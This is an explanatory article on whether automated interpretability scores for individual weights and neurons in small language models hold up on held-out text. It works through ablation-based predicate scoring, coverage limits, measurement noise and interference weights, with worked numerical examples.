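# Do interpretability scores for individual weights and neurons hold up on fresh data?

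## What it means to score a weight, and to score it again

An interpretability score measures how well a short explanation accounts for what one part of a neural network does. The part may be a neuron or a single weight (one of the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts). These scores are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Nobody can inspect millions of parts by hand, so researchers have a language model write the explanations and a program score them.

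A weight's score also depends on the text used to compute it. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) scored explanations of individual weights in four small language models, then scored the same explanations again on text not used to write or choose them. In one model, whose training forces most weights to zero, the share of nonzero weights that passed fell from 37.3% to 35.3%. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model, it fell from 12.0% to 5.0%. Understanding what these percentages count and why the two models differ so much requires some background on what a weight does.

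### Weights and neurons

A language model takes text split into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers at each token position, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers that add to it. Each entry in the list is a channel. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately, and they contain most of the weights studied in this literature.

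Inside an MLP layer, each neuron multiplies every channel value by a weight of its own, sums the products, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function that flattens most negative sums to about zero. For neuron j, with channel values xᵢ, weights Wᵢⱼ and a constant bⱼ:

hⱼ = φ( Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ xᵢ + bⱼ )

The result hⱼ is the neuron's activation. Each incoming weight Wᵢⱼ fixes how strongly channel i acts on neuron j, in every text and at every position. A second set of weights then adds multiples of the activation back into the channels. Even the one-layer transformer that Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has 262,144 incoming weights in its MLP layer, one for each pairing of its 256 channels and 1,024 neurons.

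Explaining a neuron is different from explaining its weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe a neuron, in a model of Python code, that is active mostly on numeric tokens. It has nine nonzero incoming weights, whose explanations differ by the length of the number (one, two or three digits), though some are more generic. The label "detects digits" is correct for the neuron but leaves out these differences between its weights.

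### Taking one weight away

To find out what a weight does, researchers usually use ablation. They set the weight to zero, leave everything else alone, and run the model again on the same text. Comparing the two runs requires a measure of how good or how different the predictions are, and researchers use two such measures.

Training minimises cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, averaged over positions and measured in nats. Turner and colleagues' model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so spreading the probability evenly would give a loss of ln 4,096, or about 8.3 nats per token. Training reduced the loss to about 3.33, the same as if the model always assigned the correct token a probability of 1 in 28. The ablation effect of a weight, written ΔCE, is the loss without the weight minus the loss with it.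 A positive value means the weight was improving the predictions.

Removing a single weight has little effect on the average loss over a whole corpus. In one of the clearer cases in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study, removing a weight raises the average loss by 0.00042 nats. Practically all of that rise comes from positions where the current token is "import" or "from", and there the removal makes a real difference to what the model predicts.

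Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole predictions and does not depend on which token was correct. For predictions p and q, it is the sum, over all tokens, of p × ln(p/q). For example, the intact model might give three candidate tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the ablated model might give them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If the correct token is the one at 0.6, the loss at this position does not change, but the KL divergence is about 0.22 nats. KL divergence therefore shows the positions where a weight has an effect, and the change in loss shows whether that effect improves the prediction.

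A weight's first and second scores can differ greatly when each is an average over a corpus. Turner and colleagues point out that a single weight typically lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it on others, so it takes a great deal of text to establish even the sign of its average effect.

### Which kind of sparsity

"Sparse" has at least three meanings in this field, but most of what follows uses it for weight-sparse models, in which most of the weights are exactly zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained such models at OpenAI by keeping only the largest weights at each training step. In the sparsest of them, roughly 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few channels. A dense model has almost no zero weights.

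Activation sparsity means that most neurons output zero on any given token, which can happen even when all of a model's weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues also imposed a mild form of it, with about 1 in 4 activations nonzero, so their models are sparse in both weights and activations.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, has 397 billion parameters and activates 17 billion of them on each pass (Willison, 2026). Gao and colleagues class such models as weight-dense because the inactive weights are not zero, although people often call the architecture sparse.

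### Superposition

The standard explanation for why zeros make the remaining weights easier to read starts from superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons. (A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this word is French".) *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks trained on synthetic data. A network with two dimensions stored only the two most important of five features when the features were always present. When they were rare, it stored more than two, in directions that could not all be at right angles to one another. In a large network, which has many more dimensions, the directions can be close to right angles but not exactly at them, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This is called interference. A neuron in such a network may be polysemantic,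 meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Each of its incoming weights then affects all of those responses, so there is no reason to expect any single weight to have a short description.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic's interpretability team, extended the point from features to the connections between them. If features share dimensions, the connections between them must too, and some of the resulting connections are by-products that do not improve the model's predictions and may worsen them. Turner and colleagues later found an example in their one-layer transformer, where the token "IN" pushes the prediction toward "utions" even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This shows that a trained transformer can contain strong connections with no useful role. It is only indirect evidence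 about raw weights, because the connection is a virtual weight, a product of whole matrices that does not correspond to any single stored number.

Willison quotes an explainer by Sam Rose on "super weights" in dense models, single numbers whose removal can turn a model's output into gibberish. Such weights are rare, and knowing that one is indispensable isn't enough to know which inputs it matters for or what it does.

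### Why one task is not enough

Much of the work on circuits, the small subnetworks behind particular behaviours, begins by choosing a behaviour. The researcher collects examples of it, removes everything the network does not need to handle them, and studies what is left. Gao and colleagues did this for 20 small Python tasks. In one, the network had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The core of that circuit had four components, and the circuit uses 9 of their 41 connections to the rest of the network.

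We can't learn from the task what the other 32 do, because it contains only situations in which the 9 suffice. When Gao and colleagues checked the circuit's parts against the model's general training text, some kept a single meaning and others did not. An account of a weight based on one task may therefore be accurate for that task but false, or at least badly incomplete, for the weight in general.

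This is the case for explanations that hold over the whole training distribution, the full range of text the model learned from. Task-based study also finds only the behaviours that somebody thought to look for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim emphasise this limit and note that starting from the weights makes it possible to describe those that belong to no named circuit. Turner and colleagues state the larger ambition of reading a network like a computer program, with a description that does not change from context to context.

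It is reasonable to ask for less than one short description that holds over all text. Gao and colleagues think that understanding a frontier model across its entire pretraining distribution would take prohibitive resources, and suggest concentrating on narrow areas that matter for safety, such as deception. A weight with several distinct uses can also fail the global test, even though its role within a single task may be clear. A low pass rate therefore does not prove that a model's weights are meaningless.

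### From neurons to weights

Automated scoring in its present form goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023). *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to explain neurons in the older model GPT-2. The technology news site The Decoder summarised the procedure in three steps. First, GPT-4 received passages of text with a neuron's activations on them and wrote an explanation of the neuron. Next, GPT-4 used the explanation to simulate the activations of a neuron that matched it. The score came from comparing the simulated activations with the real ones.

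OpenAI's announcement of the same title reported explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more, about a third of one percent, and the vast majority scored poorly. According to its list of contributions, the team also experimented with scoring by ablation and with explanations based on the weights between neurons, so the elements of the later work were already available in 2023.

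*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) then extended the approach from neurons to features, which are directions in a model's activations that a separate network is trained to extract, in the hope that each has one meaning. Work on single weights came last. In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), a newsletter from the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, included a note on an early version of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's project. In that version, a weight counted as understood if someone could write a small program that correctly predicts when the weight matters.

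The 2023 simulation score measures how well a neuron's activations can be guessed from an explanation. The weight score instead measures how well an explanation picks out the positions where the weight affects the model's output. The test switches the weight on and off at those positions and measures the loss. A language model still has to write the explanation, but it doesn't have to judge whether the explanation fits.

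### Three things a good score might mean

Suppose a teacher gives thirty pupils a spelling test of twenty words, picks the pupil with the best mark, 19 out of 20, and tests that pupil the next day on twenty other words. The second mark is 16. The mark can fall like this even if the pupil spells as well as before, because marks depend partly on which words happen to be on the test, and the teacher picked the pupil whose first mark was highest. Even if all thirty pupils could spell exactly four words in five, at least one of them would get 19 or better on such a test about 88% of the time.

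The language model writes many candidate explanations of a weight from one body of text, and the program keeps whichever scores best on that text. This is the in-sample score. A held-out score comes from text used in neither writing nor choosing the explanation, so it tests whether the result repeats on fresh text. For Pythia-70m, the success rate fell from 12.0% in-sample to 5.0% held-out, which shows that more than half of the apparent successes can fail to repeat.

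A score may repeat perfectly and still not measure what people think it measures. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-2 explanations by treating each one as a set of predictions about when its neuron would be active. Even for the top 0.6% of neurons, which GPT-4's own assessment rated as well explained, the explanations were far from faithful. Weight scores avoid some of this problem because they are based on the model's actual loss. But they cover less than the word "interpretable" suggests. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say explicitly that their scores concern when a weight matters and leave open what it computes.

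Retesting an explanation on the same kind of text doesn't show how well it works on other kinds, just as a teacher who tests only words from children's stories can't learn how the pupil copes with medical vocabulary. OpenAI warned in 2023 that its explanations described a correlation between text and activation, without the mechanism behind it, so even the high-scoring ones might do very poorly on text unlike the original. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't test this, since their held-out text comes from the same corpus as the text used to produce the explanations. For the "import" and "from" weight, that corpus is Python code, where both words introduce modules. "From" is also common in ordinary English but has other uses there, so a held-out score on Python is no evidence either way about whether the weight matters in ordinary English.

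## How a single weight gets its score

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored weights in four models, running each model on text similar to its training data. One is Gao and colleagues' sparse Python model. Two are story models, one sparse and one dense, that Drori (2026) trained for *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. The fourth is Pythia-70m, trained on The Pile, a large and varied collection of text.

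| Model | Share of weights at zero | Text for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model | about 99% | CodeParrot, a public collection of Python code |
| Sparse story model | about 98% | SimpleStories, its training corpus |
| Dense story model | almost none | SimpleStories, its training corpus |
| Pythia-70m | almost none | The Pile |

The Python model's training text, which two OpenAI models generated, is not public, so CodeParrot stands in for it. As a check, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured the model's loss: 2.34 nats per token on CodeParrot, 3.70 on English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia. The model predicts Python better than English or French, but this is weak evidence that CodeParrot resembles its training text. Lin and colleagues, who built displays of the same model's neurons, found that comments, strings and variable names in existing Python datasets usually contain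 words that were absent from the model's training text. The neurons' strongest activations on such text were uninterpretable, so Lin and colleagues simplified their dataset. If the mismatch affects weights in the same way, CodeParrot probably makes the sparse model look less interpretable than it is.

The two story models differ in width as well as sparsity, although Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe them as having the same architecture. Both have two layers, but Drori lists the dense model with 128 channels and about 1.4 million nonzero weights. The sparse model that fits the stated 98% sparsity has 1,024 channels and about 0.5 million nonzero weights.

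### From one weight to a hundred predicates

The procedure picks a nonzero weight at random from an MLP layer. It runs the model over the text twice, once unchanged and once with that weight set to zero, and records the KL divergence between the two predictions at every position.

Ablating a weight that connects a channel to a neuron changes the neuron's input by the weight times the channel's value, so it has no effect at positions where the channel is zero. This is common in the Python model, where an MLP layer can read only about a quarter of the channels at any position and treats the rest as zero.

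The program then ranks the positions by KL divergence and keeps the top ones that together account for 90% of the total. It passes snippets containing each of these positions and the 8 tokens on either side to a language model, by default Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The language model writes a one-line description in English and a predicate, which is a short Python function that takes the list of tokens and a position and returns true or false. For the weight that matters at "import" and "from", the predicate checks whether the token at that position, stripped of surrounding spaces, is one of those two words.

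According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, the prompt shows the language model only places where the weight has an effect and asks for a predicate that covers them, elegant or not. The predicates may therefore be too broad, and the scoring has to catch this. The language model writes 100 candidates for each weight, and the program keeps the one with the best score. Nobody edits the code, which sometimes contains minor hallucinations.

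Only the code affects the score, so the description can mislead readers about what passed the test. One weight in Pythia-70m is described as "technical and structured delimiters", but its predicate is true at a backslash, an opening brace, a full stop, a double quotation mark or a comma. Full stops and commas are common in ordinary prose, so the code covers much more than the description suggests.

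### Putting the weight back

To score a candidate, the program removes the weight everywhere and then restores it only at the positions where the predicate is true. If the predicate describes when the weight matters, the loss should return to its normal level. The program also tries restoring the weight only where the predicate is false, which should not move the loss back toward normal.

Write CE(all) for the average loss of the intact model, CE(none) for the loss with the weight gone everywhere, CE(f) for the loss with the weight present only where predicate f is true, and CE(not f) for the loss with the weight present only where f is false. The ablation effect is ΔCE = CE(none) − CE(all). Then:

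recovery(f) = 1 − [CE(f) − CE(all)] / ΔCE

inverse(f) = 1 − [CE(not f) − CE(all)] / ΔCE

score(f) = the smaller of recovery(f) and 1 − inverse(f)

A perfect predicate has a recovery of 1, an inverse of 0 and a score of 1. A useless predicate that is true at every position gets the same values, because restoring the weight everywhere gives back the intact model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore limit coverage, the fraction of positions at which the predicate is true. The program discards any candidate that is never true or is true at more than half of all positions. A weight passes if its best remaining candidate scores at least 0.75.

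Scoring a single weight takes a lot of computation, because each candidate within the coverage limit needs two more runs over the text. A weight with 100 such candidates takes 202 runs, including the original two.

The formulas also work for a weight whose removal lowers the loss, because ΔCE keeps its sign. A passing predicate for such a weight describes where the weight makes the predictions worse.

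### Two checks or one?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim present recovery and inverse as complementary checks. Recovery is meant to show that the predicate accounts for the weight's effect, and inverse is meant to catch predicates that are too broad. But a predicate that is always true passes both, which suggests that inverse catches broad predicates less reliably than this description implies.

The following derivation, which is not in their paper, shows why. It needs one extra assumption, that the effects of the weight at different positions add up. Let dₚ be the amount by which the weight's presence at position p lowers the total loss, and let N be the number of positions. Then:

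ΔCE = (1/N) × the sum of dₚ over all positions

CE(none) − CE(f) = (1/N) × the sum of dₚ over positions where f is true

Since recovery(f) equals [CE(none) − CE(f)] / ΔCE, dividing the second line by the first gives:

recovery(f) = (sum of dₚ where f is true) / (sum of dₚ everywhere)

By the same steps, inverse(f) is the sum of dₚ where f is false, divided by the sum everywhere. The two fractions add up to 1, so 1 − inverse(f) equals recovery(f). The score is therefore a single quantity, the share of the weight's net effect on the loss that falls where the predicate is true. Only the coverage limit rules out broad predicates.

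The assumption that the effects at different positions add up is exact in a model's last MLP layer. MLP layers don't mix positions, so removing a weight at one position can affect other positions only through a later attention layer, and no attention layer follows the last MLP layer. In earlier layers the assumption is an approximation, though probably a good one, because removing a single weight changes the model so little.

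It would be much less safe for large interventions. Drori found that when pruning removes most of a model's components at once, the normalisation step before the output scales up the remaining ones, so a few components can appear to do the work of many. Holding the normalisation at its original scale made the circuits much larger.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim publish recovery and inverse for a number of individual weights, so the prediction is easy to test.

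| Weight, by where its predicate is true | Model | Recovery | Inverse | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "import" or "from" | Sparse Python | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| List items in single quotation marks | Sparse Python | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| "as" | Sparse story | 1.22 | −0.22 | 1.00 |
| "would" or "could" | Sparse story | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Commas, among other tokens | Dense story | 0.96 | 0.10 | 1.06 |
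| Five delimiters | Pythia-70m | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.98 |

Four of the six fit exactly, allowing for rounding, which can shift a sum by up to 0.01. The researchers picked this small set of examples for display, but it includes both passes and failures and shows a clear pattern.

In general, a sum above 1 would mean that the two partial restorations recover some of the same loss. A sum below 1 would mean that part of the benefit appears only when the weight is present in both sets of positions, for example because a later attention layer combines information from the two.

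Neither explanation can account for the 1.06, because that weight is in the second of the dense story model's two layers, where no attention follows and the sum has to be 1. The discrepancy must come from the measurement, perhaps from numerical error or from computing the two figures on different text. It is only about 6% of the weight's total ablation effect of 0.000061 nats, or less than 0.000004 nats. The gap for Pythia-70m is even smaller, and numerical error could easily produce it.

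### Ten tokens by hand

This example uses the first ten tokens of a short Python script, which imports the square-root function and then begins to use it. The effects below are invented. Each is how much the weight's presence lowers the loss, in thousandths of a nat, so a negative number means the weight makes the prediction worse.

| from | math | import | sqrt | line break | x | = | sqrt | ( | 2 |
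|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

The effects sum to 10, so ΔCE is 1 thousandth of a nat per token. Here is how six candidate predicates would do, assuming that effects add up:

| True when the token is | Coverage | Recovery | Inverse | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "import" or "from" | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1.1 | passes |
| "import", "from" or "sqrt" | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | passes |
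| a word of four letters or more | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | passes |
| "from" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | fails |
| "sqrt" | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.3 | −0.3 | fails |
| any word or letter | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | none | over the coverage limit |

The top score is above 1 because the weight hurts the model at "sqrt". A model that keeps the weight only at "import" and "from" gets the benefit without the harm, so it does slightly better than the intact model. A score above 1 is valid because the score is a share of a net total, and a part can be larger than the total when other parts are negative. Turner and colleagues observed that a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, which suggests that scores above 1 should be fairly common in real models.

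Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim treat such values in two ways. They flag a recovery above 1 as numerically unreliable and attribute it to a very small ΔCE. But they also list the "as" weight, which has a recovery of 1.22, among their strongest examples, and they take negative inverse values in the sparse models as direct evidence of a real, localised effect. If effects add up, a recovery above 1 implies a negative inverse, and vice versa. A recovery above 1 therefore isn't enough to show that a weight's effect is too small to measure well, though it may be.

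A score of 1.22 means the predicate is incomplete. Away from "as", the weight has a net effect in the opposite direction, equal to 22% of ΔCE, which the predicate doesn't describe. The invented example has the same problem. The predicate that includes "sqrt" describes more fully when the weight matters, but it scores 0.8 and the other scores 1.1, so the program would keep the less complete one.

The procedure uses two different measures, which is part of the problem. It finds the relevant positions by KL divergence, which is never negative, so helpful and harmful effects both count. It then chooses among candidate predicates by their share of the net change in loss, where harmful effects offset helpful ones. A predicate that accurately identifies every position where the weight changes the predictions can therefore score lower than one that covers only the helpful positions.

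The example also shows that the coverage limit is loose. "A word of four letters or more" is not a useful description of a weight that deals with import statements, but it passes with a score of 0.8. Coverage below the limit doesn't affect the score, so a predicate true at 1% of positions scores the same as one true at 49% if both capture the same share of the effect, although the first is far more informative. At the limit, a weight can pass with 75% of its effect in half of the text.

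### What a random predicate would score

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compare their threshold of 0.75 with the expected score of a predicate unrelated to the weight. If such a predicate is true at randomly chosen positions with coverage p, it captures on average a share p of the effect. Its recovery is then about p, its inverse's recovery is about 1 − p, and its score is about p. Since p can't exceed 0.5, the expected score is at most about 0.5, well below the threshold.

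The limit of 0.5 applies to the average, but single draws can score well above it. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten tokens in the example, and 62 of them, about a quarter, score at least 0.75. Most of these include both "from" and "import". The spread shrinks when a weight acts at thousands of positions, because a random half of them will contain roughly half of the effect, but it stays wide when a few positions account for nearly all of the effect. The language model's candidates aren't random, but 100 attempts still leave plenty of room for high scores by luck.

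### Weights that need context

A weight's score can depend heavily on which tokens the predicates may refer to. One weight in the Python model, part of the circuit that closes strings, lowers the probability of a closing quotation mark while the string is still open. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim limited predicates to the current token, the best one scored −0.98. When they allowed predicates to refer to tokens up to 8 positions back, the best score rose to 0.83, which passes.

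The best token-only predicate scored −0.98, whereas a predicate true only at a single position where the weight does nothing would score about 0. To score that low, the token-only predicate must have covered positions where the weight's net effect was almost as large as its total effect but in the opposite direction. This happens because a quotation mark can open or close a string, the weight has different effects in the two cases, and the token alone doesn't show which case it is. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite this result as their reason for giving the language model 8 tokens of context on either side.

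They also show the incoming weights of two neurons from the circuit, one active on double quotation marks and one on single. Gao and colleagues instead describe one neuron that responds to both kinds of mark and another that tells them apart, and their neuron numbers are different. They released several models, so the two descriptions may come from different ones. One weight of the single-quote neuron scores 0.98, but another, the list-item weight in the table of published pairs, scores only 0.34.

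Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim present the digit neuron's nine incoming weights as separate gates, each with its own predicate, that together make up the neuron's response to digits. An asterisk marks weights whose ablation effect is below 0.00001 nats, because their scores are less reliable.

A neuron in the sparse story model has a more varied set of inputs. Judged by its activations, it detects speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered". It has 86 nonzero incoming weights, of which 66 have effects too small to measure. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sorted the other 20 by their predicates:

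- Six raise the neuron's activation at speech verbs.
- Three lower it at verbs of thinking, such as "believed" and "understood".
- One lowers it at "would" and "could".
- Seven act at commas and full stops.
- Three have narrower triggers, including the "as" weight.

This gives a much fuller picture than the label "speech-verb detector", but the grouping is less strict than the scoring. The researchers keep the "would" and "could" weight in the group because its predicate fits with those of its neighbours, even though it scores 0.27, far below the threshold. They may well be right, but this is the kind of judgement that automated scoring is meant to replace.

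Adding up the scores of separate weights also doesn't explain a neuron. If one weight pushes the neuron's input far below zero, the neuron's output is close to zero, and removing a second weight changes almost nothing. The second weight might still matter a great deal if the first were absent. Ablating one weight at a time can't detect this dependence.

### What a predicate cannot express

Most of the predicates check a single token, for example whether it is a digit or is on a short list. A smaller number check a neighbour, such as whether the previous word ends in "-ed". Few look beyond two or three adjacent tokens. The predicates' median length is no more than four lines in any of the four models, so longer code doesn't explain the sparse models' higher scores.

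Short tests like these can't capture meaning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give the example of whether a phrase refers to a person, which no list of tokens can settle. The tests also can't easily keep track of something across a long passage. A test that looks back 8 tokens can recognise a short open string, but it will miss one whose opening quotation mark is 20 tokens back. The Python model's vocabulary of only 2,048 tokens makes this worse, because many words are split into fragments and a test on one token may cover only a piece of a name.

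Predicates also return only true or false, but some units in these networks carry information in how strongly they activate. In the Python models, Gao and colleagues found units with three distinct activation levels, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. Other units activate more strongly as the text goes on. A predicate can mark the positions where a weight connected to such a unit matters, but it cannot describe the activation levels.

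A weight that depends on any of these things fails the test even if a person could explain it in a sentence. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that their pass rates are a lower bound on what the method could find. That is fair with respect to the predicate vocabulary, since a richer one could let some failing weights pass, as looking back did for the string-closing weight. But the coverage limit allows descriptions as loose as "a word of four letters or more", and a stricter limit could only lower the rates.

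## Weights whose effect is too small to measure well

Recovery and inverse both divide by the ablation effect ΔCE, which is estimated from a limited amount of text. A small error in that estimate hardly changes the score of a weight with a large effect, but if the weight has almost no effect, the error can be larger than the effect and the score can take nearly any value.

### Dividing by almost nothing

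In an invented example, a weight lowers the loss by 10 millionths of a nat per token, of which 8 come from positions where the predicate is true and 2 from everywhere else. If the effects at different positions are additive, the score is 8/10, or 0.8. The first row below shows these true values, and the other rows show values that a small sample of text might give.

| Effect where the predicate is true | Effect elsewhere | ΔCE | Score |
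|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 8 | −2 | 6 | 1.33 |
| 8 | −7 | 1 | 8.00 |
| 8 | −8 | 0 | undefined |
| 8 | −9 | −1 | −8.00 |
| −6 | −2 | −8 | 0.75 |

Between the third row and the fifth, the effect elsewhere changes by only 2 millionths of a nat, but the score goes from 8 to −8. In the last row both effects are negative, so the weight appears to harm the model, but it still passes because the two minus signs cancel in the division.

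Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that weights with tiny effects can score high by accident. The coverage limit rules out predicates that score high because they are true almost everywhere, but it doesn't prevent the scores in the table, which can occur at any coverage. All 100 candidates for a weight share the same ΔCE. If that value happens to be close to zero, many of their scores will be extreme, and the program keeps the highest.

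Averaging the scores from several samples does little to fix this. If nine samples give 0.5 and a tenth gives 8, the average is 1.25, well over the threshold. The robust rate partly guards against this, because one extreme value also makes the average less certain. Adding up the effects from all the samples and dividing once at the end would be steadier.

### How much text is enough

An average over n tokens has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the effect from token to token. Dividing by the average effect μ gives the relative error:

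relative error = σ / (√n × |μ|)

Suppose a weight has an average effect of 0.00001 nats and a standard deviation of 0.001. With 100,000 tokens, the standard error is 0.001/316, or about 0.0000032 nats, which is 32% of the effect. Reducing this to 10% takes a million tokens. If the average effect is 0.000001 nats and the standard deviation is the same, reaching 10% takes 100 million tokens.

| Average effect (nats) | Relative error at 100,000 tokens | Chance of the wrong sign at 100,000 tokens | Tokens for a 10% error |
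|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 32% | 0.08% | 1 million |
| 0.000001 | 316% | 38% | 100 million |

A weight that fits the first row might act at one token in 10,000 and lower the loss there by 0.1 nats every time. A sample of 100,000 tokens contains about ten such positions, which is too few to measure the weight's average effect precisely. A weight that fits the second row might change the loss by the same amount at the same positions, but lower it 55% of the time and raise it 45% of the time. These changes nearly cancel, so its average effect is a tenth as large.

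The second weight still affects the model's output, and the KL divergence at the positions where it acts could be just as high as for the first. A small ΔCE can therefore mean either that a weight has little effect or that it has a substantial effect that raises the loss in some places and lowers it in others. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim group weights by the size of ΔCE, which puts both kinds together. The KL values that their program already computes could separate them.

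These calculations treat tokens as independent, so they overstate how much information 100,000 tokens of real text contain. The informative positions come in clusters, because a script that imports one module usually imports several.

On the other hand, a 32% error in ΔCE does not mean a 32% error in the score, because the numerator and the denominator come from the same text and share some of their errors. If the predicate is true wherever the weight acts, the two are the same sum. The score is then 1 in every sample, however poor the estimate of ΔCE. For a predicate with a true score of R, the standard error of the score is roughly:

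√[ (1 − R)² σ₁² + R² σ₂² ] / (√n × |μ|)

Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of the effect where the predicate is true (counting all other positions as zero), and σ₂ is the same where it is false. Suppose R is 0.8 and the variance in the first row of the table is split equally between the two sets of positions. At 100,000 tokens, the standard error of the score is then about 0.18. The weight should pass, but it would do so only about three times in five. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from positions where the predicate is false, because R² is 16 times as large as (1 − R)².

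The formula breaks down when ΔCE could plausibly be zero, as it could for the weight in the second row. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim do not state how many tokens a slice contains, so readers can't tell from the paper which weights this affects.

### The noise floor

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found ablation effects ranging from above 0.001 nats to below 0.000001 nats in all four of their models. They put the noise floor of their measurement at 0.000001 nats and say that numerical noise dominates the scores of weights below it.

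Ordinary computer arithmetic would produce a floor of about this size. Programs commonly store numbers in a 32-bit format, in which neighbouring values between 2 and 4 are about 0.00000024 apart. The Python model's loss of 2.34 nats is in that range. If the program stores its average losses this way, an effect of 0.000001 nats is about four steps wide, and the score can move only in jumps of about a quarter. Reducing this kind of error would take higher numerical precision rather than more text.

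The asterisks in the paper's figures are only a partial warning. The cut-off for the digit neuron is ten times the stated floor, whereas in the figure of the quotation-mark neurons an asterisk marks an effect at the floor. One weight of the double-quote neuron has an asterisk and a perfect score of 1.00. That score may be right despite the tiny effect, if the weight has a predicate that covers every position where it acts, or it may be an accident of rounding. We can't tell which from the score alone.

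Robustly interpretable weights are most common among those with large effects. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with effects of 0.0001 nats or more are robustly interpretable. The dense models have very few weights with effects this large. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also write that "most" of the sparse models' weights in the higher range are interpretable, which does not match their robust rate.

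Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that the concentration may arise because weak weights give the language model too little evidence, or because they have roles that the predicates can't express. Measurement error could also explain it. A weight counts as robust only if its average score is clearly above the baseline, and a weight with a noisy score can miss that standard even if its predicate is correct. Scoring the weak weights again on a hundred times as much text, and at higher numerical precision, would help distinguish these explanations.

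Until someone does that, a failure below the floor is closer to a missing result than to a negative one. The pooled rates still count it as a failure because they are shares of all the nonzero weights in the sample. The speech-verb neuron has 66 weights below the floor, which are most of its inputs. If the floor there is also 0.000001 nats and the effects are additive, their combined effect is at most 0.000066 nats, so little of the model's performance depends on them.

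### Effectiveness and helpfulness

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows what is needed to measure much smaller effects. Turner and colleagues rewrote their one-layer transformer as a set of direct connections, or virtual weights, between input tokens, positions, features and the scores of output tokens. The features are the 4,096 units of a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the output of the MLP layer. These units tend to have clearer meanings than neurons. The rewriting turns 2.9 million stored parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

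They use two measures to find interference weights, the virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the predictions, for better or worse. A transformer gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. If a is the list of a weight's contributions to the logits and p the list of probabilities, then:

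effectiveness = ½ × the average over positions of Varₚ(a)

The variance counts each token in proportion to its probability. It is zero if the weight adds the same amount to every logit, because that doesn't change the probabilities. The formula uses Fisher information to approximate the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight.

For a weight that adds an amount c to the logit of a single token with probability p, the variance is c² × p(1 − p). Adding 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.5 gives an effectiveness of 0.125 nats at that position (the exact KL divergence is 0.120), while adding 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.001 gives only 0.0005 nats. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if the token it promotes is never plausible when the weight acts. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is an example, with an effectiveness about a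 thousandth of that of the strongest connections from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the connections from "IN" by effectiveness, the top ones were to plausible continuations in capital letters, such as "T" and "E".

Helpfulness, or ΔCE, is the average change in loss when the weight is removed. It tests more directly whether a weight has a useful role. In an earlier toy model by Olah and colleagues, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the circuit that the network was trained to implement. But measuring helpfulness takes much more data.

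If a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.5, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.62 nats when that token comes next and lowers it by 0.38 nats when another token does. If the token comes next half the time, as the model predicts, the loss rises by 0.12 nats on average. If the weight adds only 0.1, the loss rises by 0.051 nats or falls by 0.049, for an average rise of 0.00125. The changes at individual positions are about a tenth as large as before, but the average is about a hundredth as large, because the rises and falls cancel more completely. Measuring the average to within 10% takes about 1,700 such positions in the first case and 160,000 in the second.

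In the earlier calculation, the standard deviation stayed fixed while the average effect fell to a tenth, so measuring the effect took a hundred times as much text. But for a weight of this kind, the standard deviation falls too, so about ten times as much text is enough.

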